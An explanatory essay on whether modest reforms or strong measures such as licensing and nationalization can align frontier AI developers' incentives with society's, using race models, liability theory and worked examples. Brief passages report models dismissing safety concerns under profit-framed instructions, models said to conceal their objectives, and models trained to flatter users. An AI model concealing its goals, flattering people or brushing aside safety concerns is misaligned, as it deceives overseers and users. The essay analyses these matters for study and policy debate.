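# Can modest reform make AI companies serve society, or are their incentives too far out of line?

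## What does it mean for an AI company to be out of line with society?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, the main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Executives from all five attended President Trump's meeting with the industry at the White House on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) also lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry trains on.

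AI companies largely decide for themselves which models to train, which dangers to test for, when and to whom to release a model, and how much to tell outsiders about these choices. These decisions affect far more people than those who make them. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) sort the possible harms by size. The smallest include a chatbot giving one person bad health advice or defaming somebody. Propaganda at scale, surveillance and job losses are in the middle, and the most extreme are weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that act against humanity. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also expect large gains in productivity and invention, which outsiders would share. So a company could fail the public by being too cautious, though most of the argument is about companies not being cautious enough.

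Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes the remark and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Every country with cars has also accepted some harm, in the form of road deaths, but countries made that tradeoff through traffic laws, driving tests and courts. According to Austin, a handful of executives and officials are making the tradeoff for AI in private meetings.

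Company misalignment is the gap between what a company has reason to do and what would serve the people its actions affect. It can arise without bad intentions. Saying that a company "wants" something is shorthand for saying that salaries, share prices, rivals and laws push the people inside it towards some decisions and away from others.

### The builder, the owner and the neighbour

Economists have two standard tools for this kind of gap, and a leaking roof is enough to explain both.

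Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to replace the roof. The builder could lay cheap felt under the tiles, and the owner wouldn't know until the roof leaked. This is a principal-agent relation, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work.

Now suppose the builder is careful about the felt but burns the old timber in the yard to avoid paying for a skip. The owner gets a sound roof at a lower price and the builder gets paid, so the contract has worked for both of them, but the neighbour's house is full of smoke. The smoke is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it.

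A frontier developer works for its shareholders, but its decisions also affect the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that the prevailing norm in American corporate law, especially in Delaware, puts shareholders' returns first when safety and profit conflict, although courts give managers considerable discretion. The public is also a little like a client who can't easily check a contractor's work, because it relies on the company to test its own product and report the results honestly.

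How well outsiders can see what an AI company is doing depends on three information gaps, which LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The principal may be unable to see whether the agent did the work faithfully, or to judge beforehand what the agent can do. Or both parties may know what happened, but the principal cannot prove it to a court or regulator. All three gaps occur at AI companies. Outsiders cannot watch a safety test or tell what an unreleased model is capable of, and an employee who knows both may have no way to prove them.

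LaCroix adds that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. An owner who could see everything could write a contract that made it profitable to use good felt, however greedy the builder, and a devoted builder can still put on the wrong roof through a misunderstanding. A reform can therefore work on information or on incentives, and success with one may not improve the other. Forcing the builder to announce the bonfire does not make burning timber more expensive. A fine for smoke achieves little if nobody can tell whose smoke it is, and people harmed by AI-written propaganda or a cyberattack will often be unable to tell who was responsible.

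### Direct and social alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. To specify which people, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system has direct alignment when it pursues the goals of its operator, which they define as whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when it pursues the broader goals of society, including everyone the system affects.

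Their example is a man named Mark who builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. The model raises political polarization. In one version of the story, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted this side effect. He gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, the software is identical, but Mark learns about the polarization and does not change course. The system is now doing what its operator wants, and the failure is social.

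In the usual arrangement, as Korinek and Balwit describe it, society imposes norms on the operator of an AI system, and the operator controls the system. Much technical safety research works on the operator's control of the system. A company that operates such a system is out of line with society when society fails to impose its norms on the company. Better technical work doesn't fix that failure and might increase the harm, because a more obedient system carries out a misaligned company's aims more exactly.

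There is some experimental evidence that a business's aims can influence the AI models it uses. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested language models in a simplified corporate scenario, with one document to judge per trial, and varied how the instructions described the job. A single sentence naming profitability as the main objective, with no hint that the model should discount risk, made the models more likely to dismiss safety concerns. Every profit-minded paraphrase tested had the same effect, including phrases as mild as "sound business judgment". The effect appeared only in borderline cases, and the instructions represented those of a business using a model, so the experiment tells us little about how a developer's own incentives shape training. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay that the security technologist Bruce Schneier published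 in August 2026, argues that developers train models to flatter users and to sound confident without good grounds because this pleases customers. The essay supports this claim with argument rather than measurement.

An altruistic developer wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Korinek and Balwit grant that a perfect altruist who carried out society's preferences would produce a socially aligned system. But if the altruist is mistaken about society's preferences, or those preferences change, the supposed altruist becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit consider this a serious risk wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake.

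### Whose interest counts as society's?

Strictly, society has no single interest for an AI company to be out of line with, although the discussion so far has assumed one. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method reliably turns individual rankings into one consistent ranking for everybody, unless it lets one person dictate the result.

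Korinek and Balwit judge whether a system is in line with society using only the comparisons people agree on. People may agree that A is better than both B and C while never agreeing on which of B and C is better. The agreed comparisons form a partial ordering, and a system (or, by extension, a company) is out of line when it makes a choice that contradicts them. Requiring only near-universal agreement, instead of universal agreement, adds more comparisons. Korinek and Balwit's examples of broad agreement include saving lives and avoiding human extinction.

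As a working standard, a company is out of line with society when it causes or risks harms that most of the affected people would reject if asked. This excludes many harms, such as the harm a company does to a rival by taking its customers, because most societies want companies to compete. Automation that destroys some jobs and creates great value is a contested case, and the standard can't settle it until people have debated it.

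Polls are a crude way to judge whether AI companies are out of line with society. Austin cites one in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data center construction to allow time for safeguards. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The 86% is close to the broad agreement that Korinek and Balwit have in mind. The 63% leaves a large minority opposed, so it is weaker evidence that any company that carries on training is defying society. Oddly, more people favoured a pause than immediate regulation, which suggests that wording matters. The polls also covered only Americans, although the models affect people everywhere.

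The gravest harms are only possibilities, which makes it harder still to judge whether a company is out of line with society. Nearly everyone would reject human extinction, but we can't infer from that how small a chance of it they would accept in exchange for, say, cures for common cancers. LaCroix's test for an AI system, whether it is aligned "enough, for whom, and at what cost", also suits companies. Misalignment comes in degrees, and a reform can be worth having even if it doesn't fully align a company with society.

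### From publishing a policy to public ownership

The proposed remedies range from very mild to very strong. They differ most clearly in who makes the final decision about training and releasing a model.

| Measure | What it does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company publishes its safety framework (its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond) and its test results | The company |
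| Internal controls | Safety staff and the board review risky decisions | The company |
| Charters | The company's founding documents commit its directors to a public purpose | The company |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether the company follows its own rules | The company |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report dangers without losing their jobs | The company |
| Fines and liability | The company pays for violations or for harm | The company |
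| Refusable licence | A regulator must approve training or release, and can say no | The regulator |
| Ban | The law forbids some kinds of model or training | The legislature |
| Public ownership | The state owns the developer | The state |

Fines and liability are the strongest measures that still count as modest reform. They and the weaker measures change a company's duties, procedures, information or costs, but leave it privately owned and free to make its own decisions. Licensing, bans and public ownership are strong measures because they take decisions away from the company, and a forced break-up would do so in part. This ranking is rough, since a large enough fine works much like a ban, and a licence that the regulator never refuses is only a formality.

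Korinek and Balwit give the usual economic rule that a tax suits an activity that does some good but that companies would otherwise do too much of, while a ban suits one so harmful that companies shouldn't do it at all. People who disagree about how dangerous the next models are will therefore disagree about remedies, even if they think equally badly of the companies.

Most of the milder measures can also be either voluntary or compulsory, and this difference matters as much as their place in the table. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the heads of six AI companies signed at the September meeting, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism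 and police yourselves." OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They say their model is FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin replies that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI body has no such overseer.

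Mandatory testing lies very near the line between modest reform and licensing. If the company may release the model whatever the result, the test is a modest reform. If a bad result stops the release, the test is in effect a licence. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies disagree on roughly this question. Anthropic wants a federal agency that can test frontier models and block a release that carries a significant risk of catastrophe. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for both models and data centers. Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision, with no general power to block releases. OpenAI would build up the government's existing testing center but does not address whether it could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release because it says the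 United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. It offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

### The reform view and the structural view

The reform view is that a combination of well-designed, modest reforms can bring frontier developers close enough to society's interests. This doesn't require the companies to be good. A factory owner who doesn't care about a river will still stop polluting it if polluting costs more than installing a filter. Rules that expose what a company does and make it pay for harm can do the same for AI, while leaving decisions with the people who understand the technology best. Government control would not obviously be safer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who hold a qualified version of the reform view, warn that governments in an arms race might become the most dangerous actors.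 They propose that company governance and regulation support each other. For example, companies with stronger safeguards could face lighter rules, and governments could appoint one or a few directors, well short of a majority. They concede that unusual corporate structures could lull regulators into doing too little.

The structural view is that frontier developers' incentives defeat modest reform, so strong measures are needed. Every modest reform leaves the decision with a company that competition and investors are pushing the other way. If the prize is large enough, the company will pay the fine, reinterpret its charter or lobby to weaken the rule. If it does hold back, a less careful rival takes its place. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot stay in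 the hands of oligarchs. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues more generally that nobody can hold the industry accountable without confronting the firms' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues more narrowly that governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" to stop OpenAI and Anthropic drifting towards profit. Yet it calls for better-targeted governance, with more attention to everyone who holds equity, including employees and big technology partners.

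Many people fit neither camp. Like the structural camp, Schneier blames market incentives in his essay and calls for structural change, but he rejects a pause and federal screening of models. He wants taxes, strong antitrust enforcement and wider duties for company directors, and he admires Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built as a public good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they put much of their hope in making society more resilient to whatever the companies release.

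Anthropic may be the strangest case, since it is a private developer asking for a regulator that could stop its own products. To a reformer, this looks like evidence that companies will accept real constraints. A structuralist can answer that, by making this request, the company has admitted it doesn't trust itself to stop them.

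## Why would a company take more risk than society wants?

A company that is careful alone may be overtaken by rivals while it tests. If it skips the tests and a disaster follows, it cannot lose more than it owns. Its staff and investors also watch revenue and release dates, and extra testing makes both look worse. These incentives make it easier to understand why Anthropic has asked for a regulator that could stop its own products.

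### The race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

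A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams suffer from a disaster too, so the model doesn't depend on the harm falling only on outsiders.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e, the chance that the AI works safely multiplied by how much the team cares who built it, so the gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, an average loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss,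 at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, they stay completely safe. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

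Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety equals its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, and a close race is very dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at μ = 2, where differences in capability matter more and skimping on safety matters less.

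| Chance of disaster at μ = 2 | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In some cases, though, extra rivals make the race safer. This happens when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five. Full information can also be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

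These results complicate the case for both strong measures and modest reform. Breaking up a developer, one of the strong measures, adds a team, and publication, the mildest reform, adds information. However, the information that raises risk in the model is about capability, which frontier developers already advertise through benchmark scores. When they publish a safety framework, they mostly disclose other kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree to slow down together.

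The model's biggest simplification is that there is one race with one winner. So far, coming second has been a good business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, yet its revenue still grew by about 45% in three months. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect this to last. Mowshowitz says its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is right, the race is becoming more like the one in the model, where only the winner gets the prize.

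### Harm larger than the company

A company that causes a disaster can go bankrupt, and after that it pays nothing more. Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's award "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't be made to pay more than it has.

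Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if one happens. Society wants the x that minimizes x + p(x)L. A company that cares only about average outcomes, and whose assets y are less than L, minimizes x + p(x)y. Each dollar spent on care benefits the company less than it benefits society, so the company spends too little, or nothing if its assets are small enough.

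The discussion so far assumes strict liability, where a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that this gives a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of making it slightly less likely. A company can then have good reason to take proper care even when its assets are less than the possible loss. But the court has to know what proper care is. The rule also leaves careful companies free to do too much of a dangerous activity, because they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care.

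Compulsory insurance can correct a company's incentives if the insurer can see how careful the company is. The insurer then charges less for more care, and the company faces the whole expected loss through its premium. If the insurer can't see this, compulsory full cover removes the last reason to be careful, and in Shavell's model care falls to zero. An insurer can check that a utility has installed a valve more easily than it can check how well the utility trains its operators, and safety work at an AI company is probably more like the training. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that requiring either minimum assets or insurance can keep out parties with few assets who ought to be allowed in.

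Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a worst-case AI disaster, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to anyone but investors, and wants a second one written for the public. It's a little unfair to blame a securities filing for being addressed to investors, but he is right that the law has created a detailed warning for them and no equivalent for the public.

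### Effort goes where the measurements are

American school reformers have long argued over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever is on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents can be right even when the test is accurate and the teachers respond strongly to money.

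Suppose a worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one it can't, and finds both equally tiring. If the employer pays even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker will shift time to it from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be the best contract. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any other task that competes with it for time.

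Selling is the part of an AI company's work that can be measured. To promote its share sale, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0bn, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and over 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the past twelve months. There is no such figure for catastrophes avoided. When no catastrophe happens, the reason could be excellent safety work, a model that was never dangerous, or luck. Nolan reports that Anthropic also says in the prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

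Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are mostly about organization. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and pay only the first group by results. It can also forbid some activities, which substitutes for rewards when nobody can measure performance. In an AI company, this suggests that the people who decide whether a model is safe to release should not have bonuses that depend on releasing it. Shares are a harder problem because they give every employee a stake in the release. A regulator can cause the same problem as an employer. If a law rewards a company for passing five named tests, the company has less reason to look for dangers those tests don't cover.

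### The investors' money

Frontier developers commit to buying computing power years before they know what they can sell. OpenAI spent $34bn in 2025 against revenue of $13bn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In February 2026 it told investors to expect a computing bill of about $600bn. By July the figure had risen to $856bn, although its forecast cash burn had fallen to $278bn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026 alone (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

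Burning $45bn a year means burning nearly $4bn a month. When a company holds back a finished model, it still has to pay most of its bills but doesn't get the new revenue. It then has to raise more money with weaker sales. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20bn. If that is accurate (the site is a minor one), OpenAI has less room for a delay than it had a year ago.

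Anthropic is in a stronger financial position. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had raised $141bn before its shares went on public sale and still had $131bn of that, and it took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In November, buyers bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), which comes to about $93.5bn. But Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800bn, around six times the cash it had before the sale.

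Those shareholders can't order the company to hurry, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Investors' influence comes from what they will pay for shares. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965bn made sense only if revenue reached $345bn to $450bn in 2030. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68bn, so sales would have to grow five to seven times. PitchBook also assumed gross margins of 40% to 50%, meaning the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. It estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if margins were below 35%. Any safety check that runs each time a customer uses a model would probably reduce that margin.

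### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two companies are about to release new models, and each must decide whether to run an extra round of safety tests.

- The tests cost a company $4bn in delay.
- If it tests and its rival doesn't, it has a 10% lower chance of a prize worth $200bn, which is an expected loss of $20bn. The rival gains the same amount.
- The tests cut the chance that the company's model causes a $10tn disaster from 2% to 1%.
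- The company has assets of $1tn, and strict liability applies.

For society, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of $10tn, or $100bn. The tests cost society only $4bn, because which company wins the prize makes no difference to society here. But the company can lose only its $1tn, so the tests save it just 1% of that, or $10bn. If its rival skips the tests, testing costs the company $24bn, so it skips them too.

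The next table shows what one company gains or loses compared with neither company testing.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | +$6bn | −$14bn |
| **Company skips** | +$20bn | $0 |

Each company is $6bn better off if both test than if neither does. But whatever its rival does, each is $14bn better off skipping the tests. So both skip, and the expected damage to society rises by $200bn. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating even though both would do better if neither cheated.

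Suppose a law requires the tests and an inspector catches half of the companies that cheat. If a company gains $14bn by cheating, the penalty must exceed $28bn to deter it, which is far more than any fine in current state AI laws. In general, the penalty must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. With everything else fixed, that gain is $6bn less than a tenth of the prize.

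| Prize | 10% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | none needed | none needed | none needed |
| $100bn | $40bn | $8bn | $4.4bn |
| $200bn | $140bn | $28bn | $15.6bn |
| $1tn | $940bn | $188bn | $104bn |
| $2tn | $1.94tn | $388bn | $216bn |

If the prize is below $60bn, the companies test even without a penalty. At $100bn, a good auditor and a fine of a few billion are enough to make them test. At $1tn with poor detection, the fine needed would take nearly everything the company owns, and at $2tn the company couldn't pay it. This is the judgment-proof problem, which applies to fines as well as to damages. When the company can't pay the fine, somebody has to stop the release beforehand, which is a strong measure.

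Reformers can change more than the size of the fine. If faster testing reduced the competitive disadvantage from 10% to 3%, the gain from cheating would disappear. Shavell's negligence rule would also shrink that gain. If the law treats the tests as proper care, a company that runs them escapes liability completely and saves 2% of $1tn, or $20bn, instead of $10bn. The gain from cheating falls to $4bn, and with a 50% chance of detection, the necessary penalty falls from $28bn to $8bn. The drawback is that the victims of a disaster at a careful company get nothing.

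A company's assets affect both whether it tests and whether it supports a rule requiring tests. The tests save it 1% of whatever a court could collect. If each company has less than $400bn to lose, that saving doesn't cover even the $4bn cost of the delay, and they would oppose a testing rule that bound them both. With more than $2.4tn, each would run the tests regardless of what its rival did. Between those amounts, each skips the tests but would welcome a rule that forced everyone to run them. A company in that position can ask for regulation while racing without being hypocritical.

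It is hard to say which of these ranges a real developer falls into. OpenAI has sought a valuation of $1tn, as Stan reports, but a company's shares would be worth very little after it caused a $10tn disaster, so its cash is a safer guide to what victims could collect. Anthropic had $131bn before its share sale, well inside the range where the tests aren't worth running even without a rival.

The example also covers only one round, while real developers compete repeatedly. If each company could see the other cheat and would respond by never testing again, cheating would gain $14bn once and lose $6bn in every later round. Neither would gain overall by cheating if each round is worth at least 70% as much to the companies as the one before. So the two could cooperate without a regulator, as long as they expect the competition to continue. A company that expects the next model to decide the competition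 has no reason to worry about losses in later rounds.

### Forces that pull the other way

Customers give AI companies a reason to be careful, but a weaker one when the harm would fall on outsiders. Businesses don't want a model that leaks data or deletes files, and much of the work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. Buyers do react to faults. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that people disliked and to worries about how long the company keeps data from one of them. But while a bank will pay more for a model that guards the bank's secrets, it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital, even though the hospital would value that highly.

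Reputation can make a company bear some of these outside harms, if people know who caused them. A model that visibly helped in a terrorist attack would frighten off customers who had nothing to do with the attack. This effect is stronger for a sudden, traceable disaster than for propaganda or lost jobs. The damage to reputation also comes too late to prevent a disaster that only happens once. In the worked example, reputation would have to be worth another $14bn in expected value to make each company test.

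Good researchers are scarce, and some won't work for a company they consider reckless, so a careful company may find it easier to hire them. But the same people usually want to work on the best models with the most computing power, and their shares are worth more if the company beats its competitors. Their influence could therefore make a company either more careful or less.

Fear of the government now influences AI companies more than it used to. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now think twice before releasing its next model, in case a similar order cost it billions in revenue. Linthicum meant this as a criticism and called the effect on research "chilling", but anyone who thinks companies release models too quickly would want some of that hesitation. Still, an unpredictable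 threat is a poor incentive, because a company that can't tell which precautions would satisfy the government may try to win its favor instead.

Founders' beliefs also affect how much risk a company takes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports. The judgment-proof argument is weaker for such a person, who would lose much more than shares in a disaster. But the race model shows how conviction can also push a founder toward more risk. Someone who believes that rivals would handle the technology badly sees their victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. This is high enmity, which leads to less safety in the model.

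### Do only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier?

Some people who hold the structural view go further and argue that only profit-maximizers can stay at the frontier. Training the best models takes computing power that only giant technology companies and very large investors can pay for. On this view, those funders won't pay if they expect the developer to shelve a finished model out of concern for humanity, so a safety-minded developer must behave like any other company or drop out.

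In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economy as a whole. They argue that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety, and that an economy built around endless growth will produce AI with the same fault. They propose treating AI as a commons and capping the resources it uses. They argue from principle and don't test how developers behave. The race model suggests that their argument misses something, because the model doesn't require money, and two governments or two charities that badly wanted to beat each other would take the same risks.

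Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available counterexample to the bolder claim. The company refused to accept a term letting the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic largely won in a district court in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or stay away. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company's legal form obliges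 it to weigh the public's interests as well as theirs.

And yet investors bought about $93.5bn of them. A frontier company gave up revenue on principle, at least in the short run, and still raised money. The refusal may have been good advertising to customers and staff, which is hard to rule out from the outside. Still, the strict claim that investors require a developer to earn as much as it can looks wrong, since they only need it to earn enough to pay its bills. How much revenue a developer can give up depends on the company. The Dina article gives a quarterly operating loss of $13.5bn for OpenAI and $567m for Anthropic, so Anthropic could much more easily afford to lose revenue on principle. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, and their shareholders own much more than a chatbot business.

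Anthropic's record is thin evidence, because it is only one company, but it suggests a weaker version of the claim, that a frontier developer can give up some revenue for its principles but is much less willing to give up its place in the race. Refusing the Pentagon lost Anthropic a customer but didn't require it to delay training its next model. Its pace is what the race model would predict. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps in the 2026 calls to slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down to investors how much it would really give up for safety.

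## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Both sides can cite Anthropic's record, since the company lost military business on principle but didn't slow its training. Much of the news about AI companies is similarly ambiguous, so it helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking at the rest of the record. Otherwise reformers can treat every kept promise as a success for reform, while structuralists treat every broken one as proof that reform is hopeless.

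### Why most news fits both views

A published safety framework is weak evidence because we would expect one under either view. A company that means to limit itself will write down its limits, but a company that doesn't will probably publish something too, since a document is easy to produce and reassures customers and legislators.

The usual remedy is to look for costly signals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could use them to convince its adversaries that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage in AI. The same idea applies to companies. An action reveals a company's aims only if a company with different aims would have had to give up too much to take it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that outsiders may struggle to judge whether a stated commitment is credible, because AI work is complex and hard to evaluate. It suggests also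 watching the signals that organizations give off in their ordinary work. One might be the computing power that a company sets aside for safety tests, if outsiders could see it.

A reform's failure is ambiguous evidence too, since the reform may have been badly designed. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticize the vague wording (one promise was about "protecting children") and the lack of any system for checking compliance. A reformer can blame poor results on these flaws, but a structuralist can reply that the companies signed because the pledges were vague.

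When a company handles a risk badly, it helps to ask whether anybody knew how to do better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems on which experts have no consensus from agreed practices that organizations fail to carry out. If a company neglects an agreed practice, its incentives are the more likely explanation.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 75%. On risk analysis, the median was 17%, and copying the best provisions would have raised it only to 39%. Not knowing how to do better is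 therefore a more plausible excuse for weak risk analysis than for weak governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, a long-standing practice at banks.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one view than under the other. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and it changes the odds like this:

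odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under the reform view ÷ probability under the structural view)

Suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance of being right. A company then publishes a safety policy, which has a probability of 0.95 under the reform view and 0.90 under the structural view. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, and belief in the reform view rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a company instead holds back a finished model at great cost while its rivals release theirs, the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.05. The ratio is then 6, and belief in the reform view rises to about 86%. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

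| Evidence | Probability under the reform view | Probability under the structural view | Ratio | Belief in the reform view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a safety policy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A company doesn't publish one | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| A voluntary pledge fails | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 40% |
| A company holds back a release at great cost while rivals ship | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 86% |
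| A company faces that choice and ships | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

Publishing a policy barely matters here, but failing to publish one is fairly informative, because nearly every company does it. (Six companies that had promised a framework still hadn't published one when Stelling and colleagues wrote, though none of them is among the main American developers.)

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from single cases, would call the held-back release a "smoking gun", meaning evidence that strongly supports a hypothesis if found but weakens it only modestly if not. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing adds little support. The reform view faces a hoop test because it would be seriously weakened if companies regularly broke rules that cost them almost nothing to obey.

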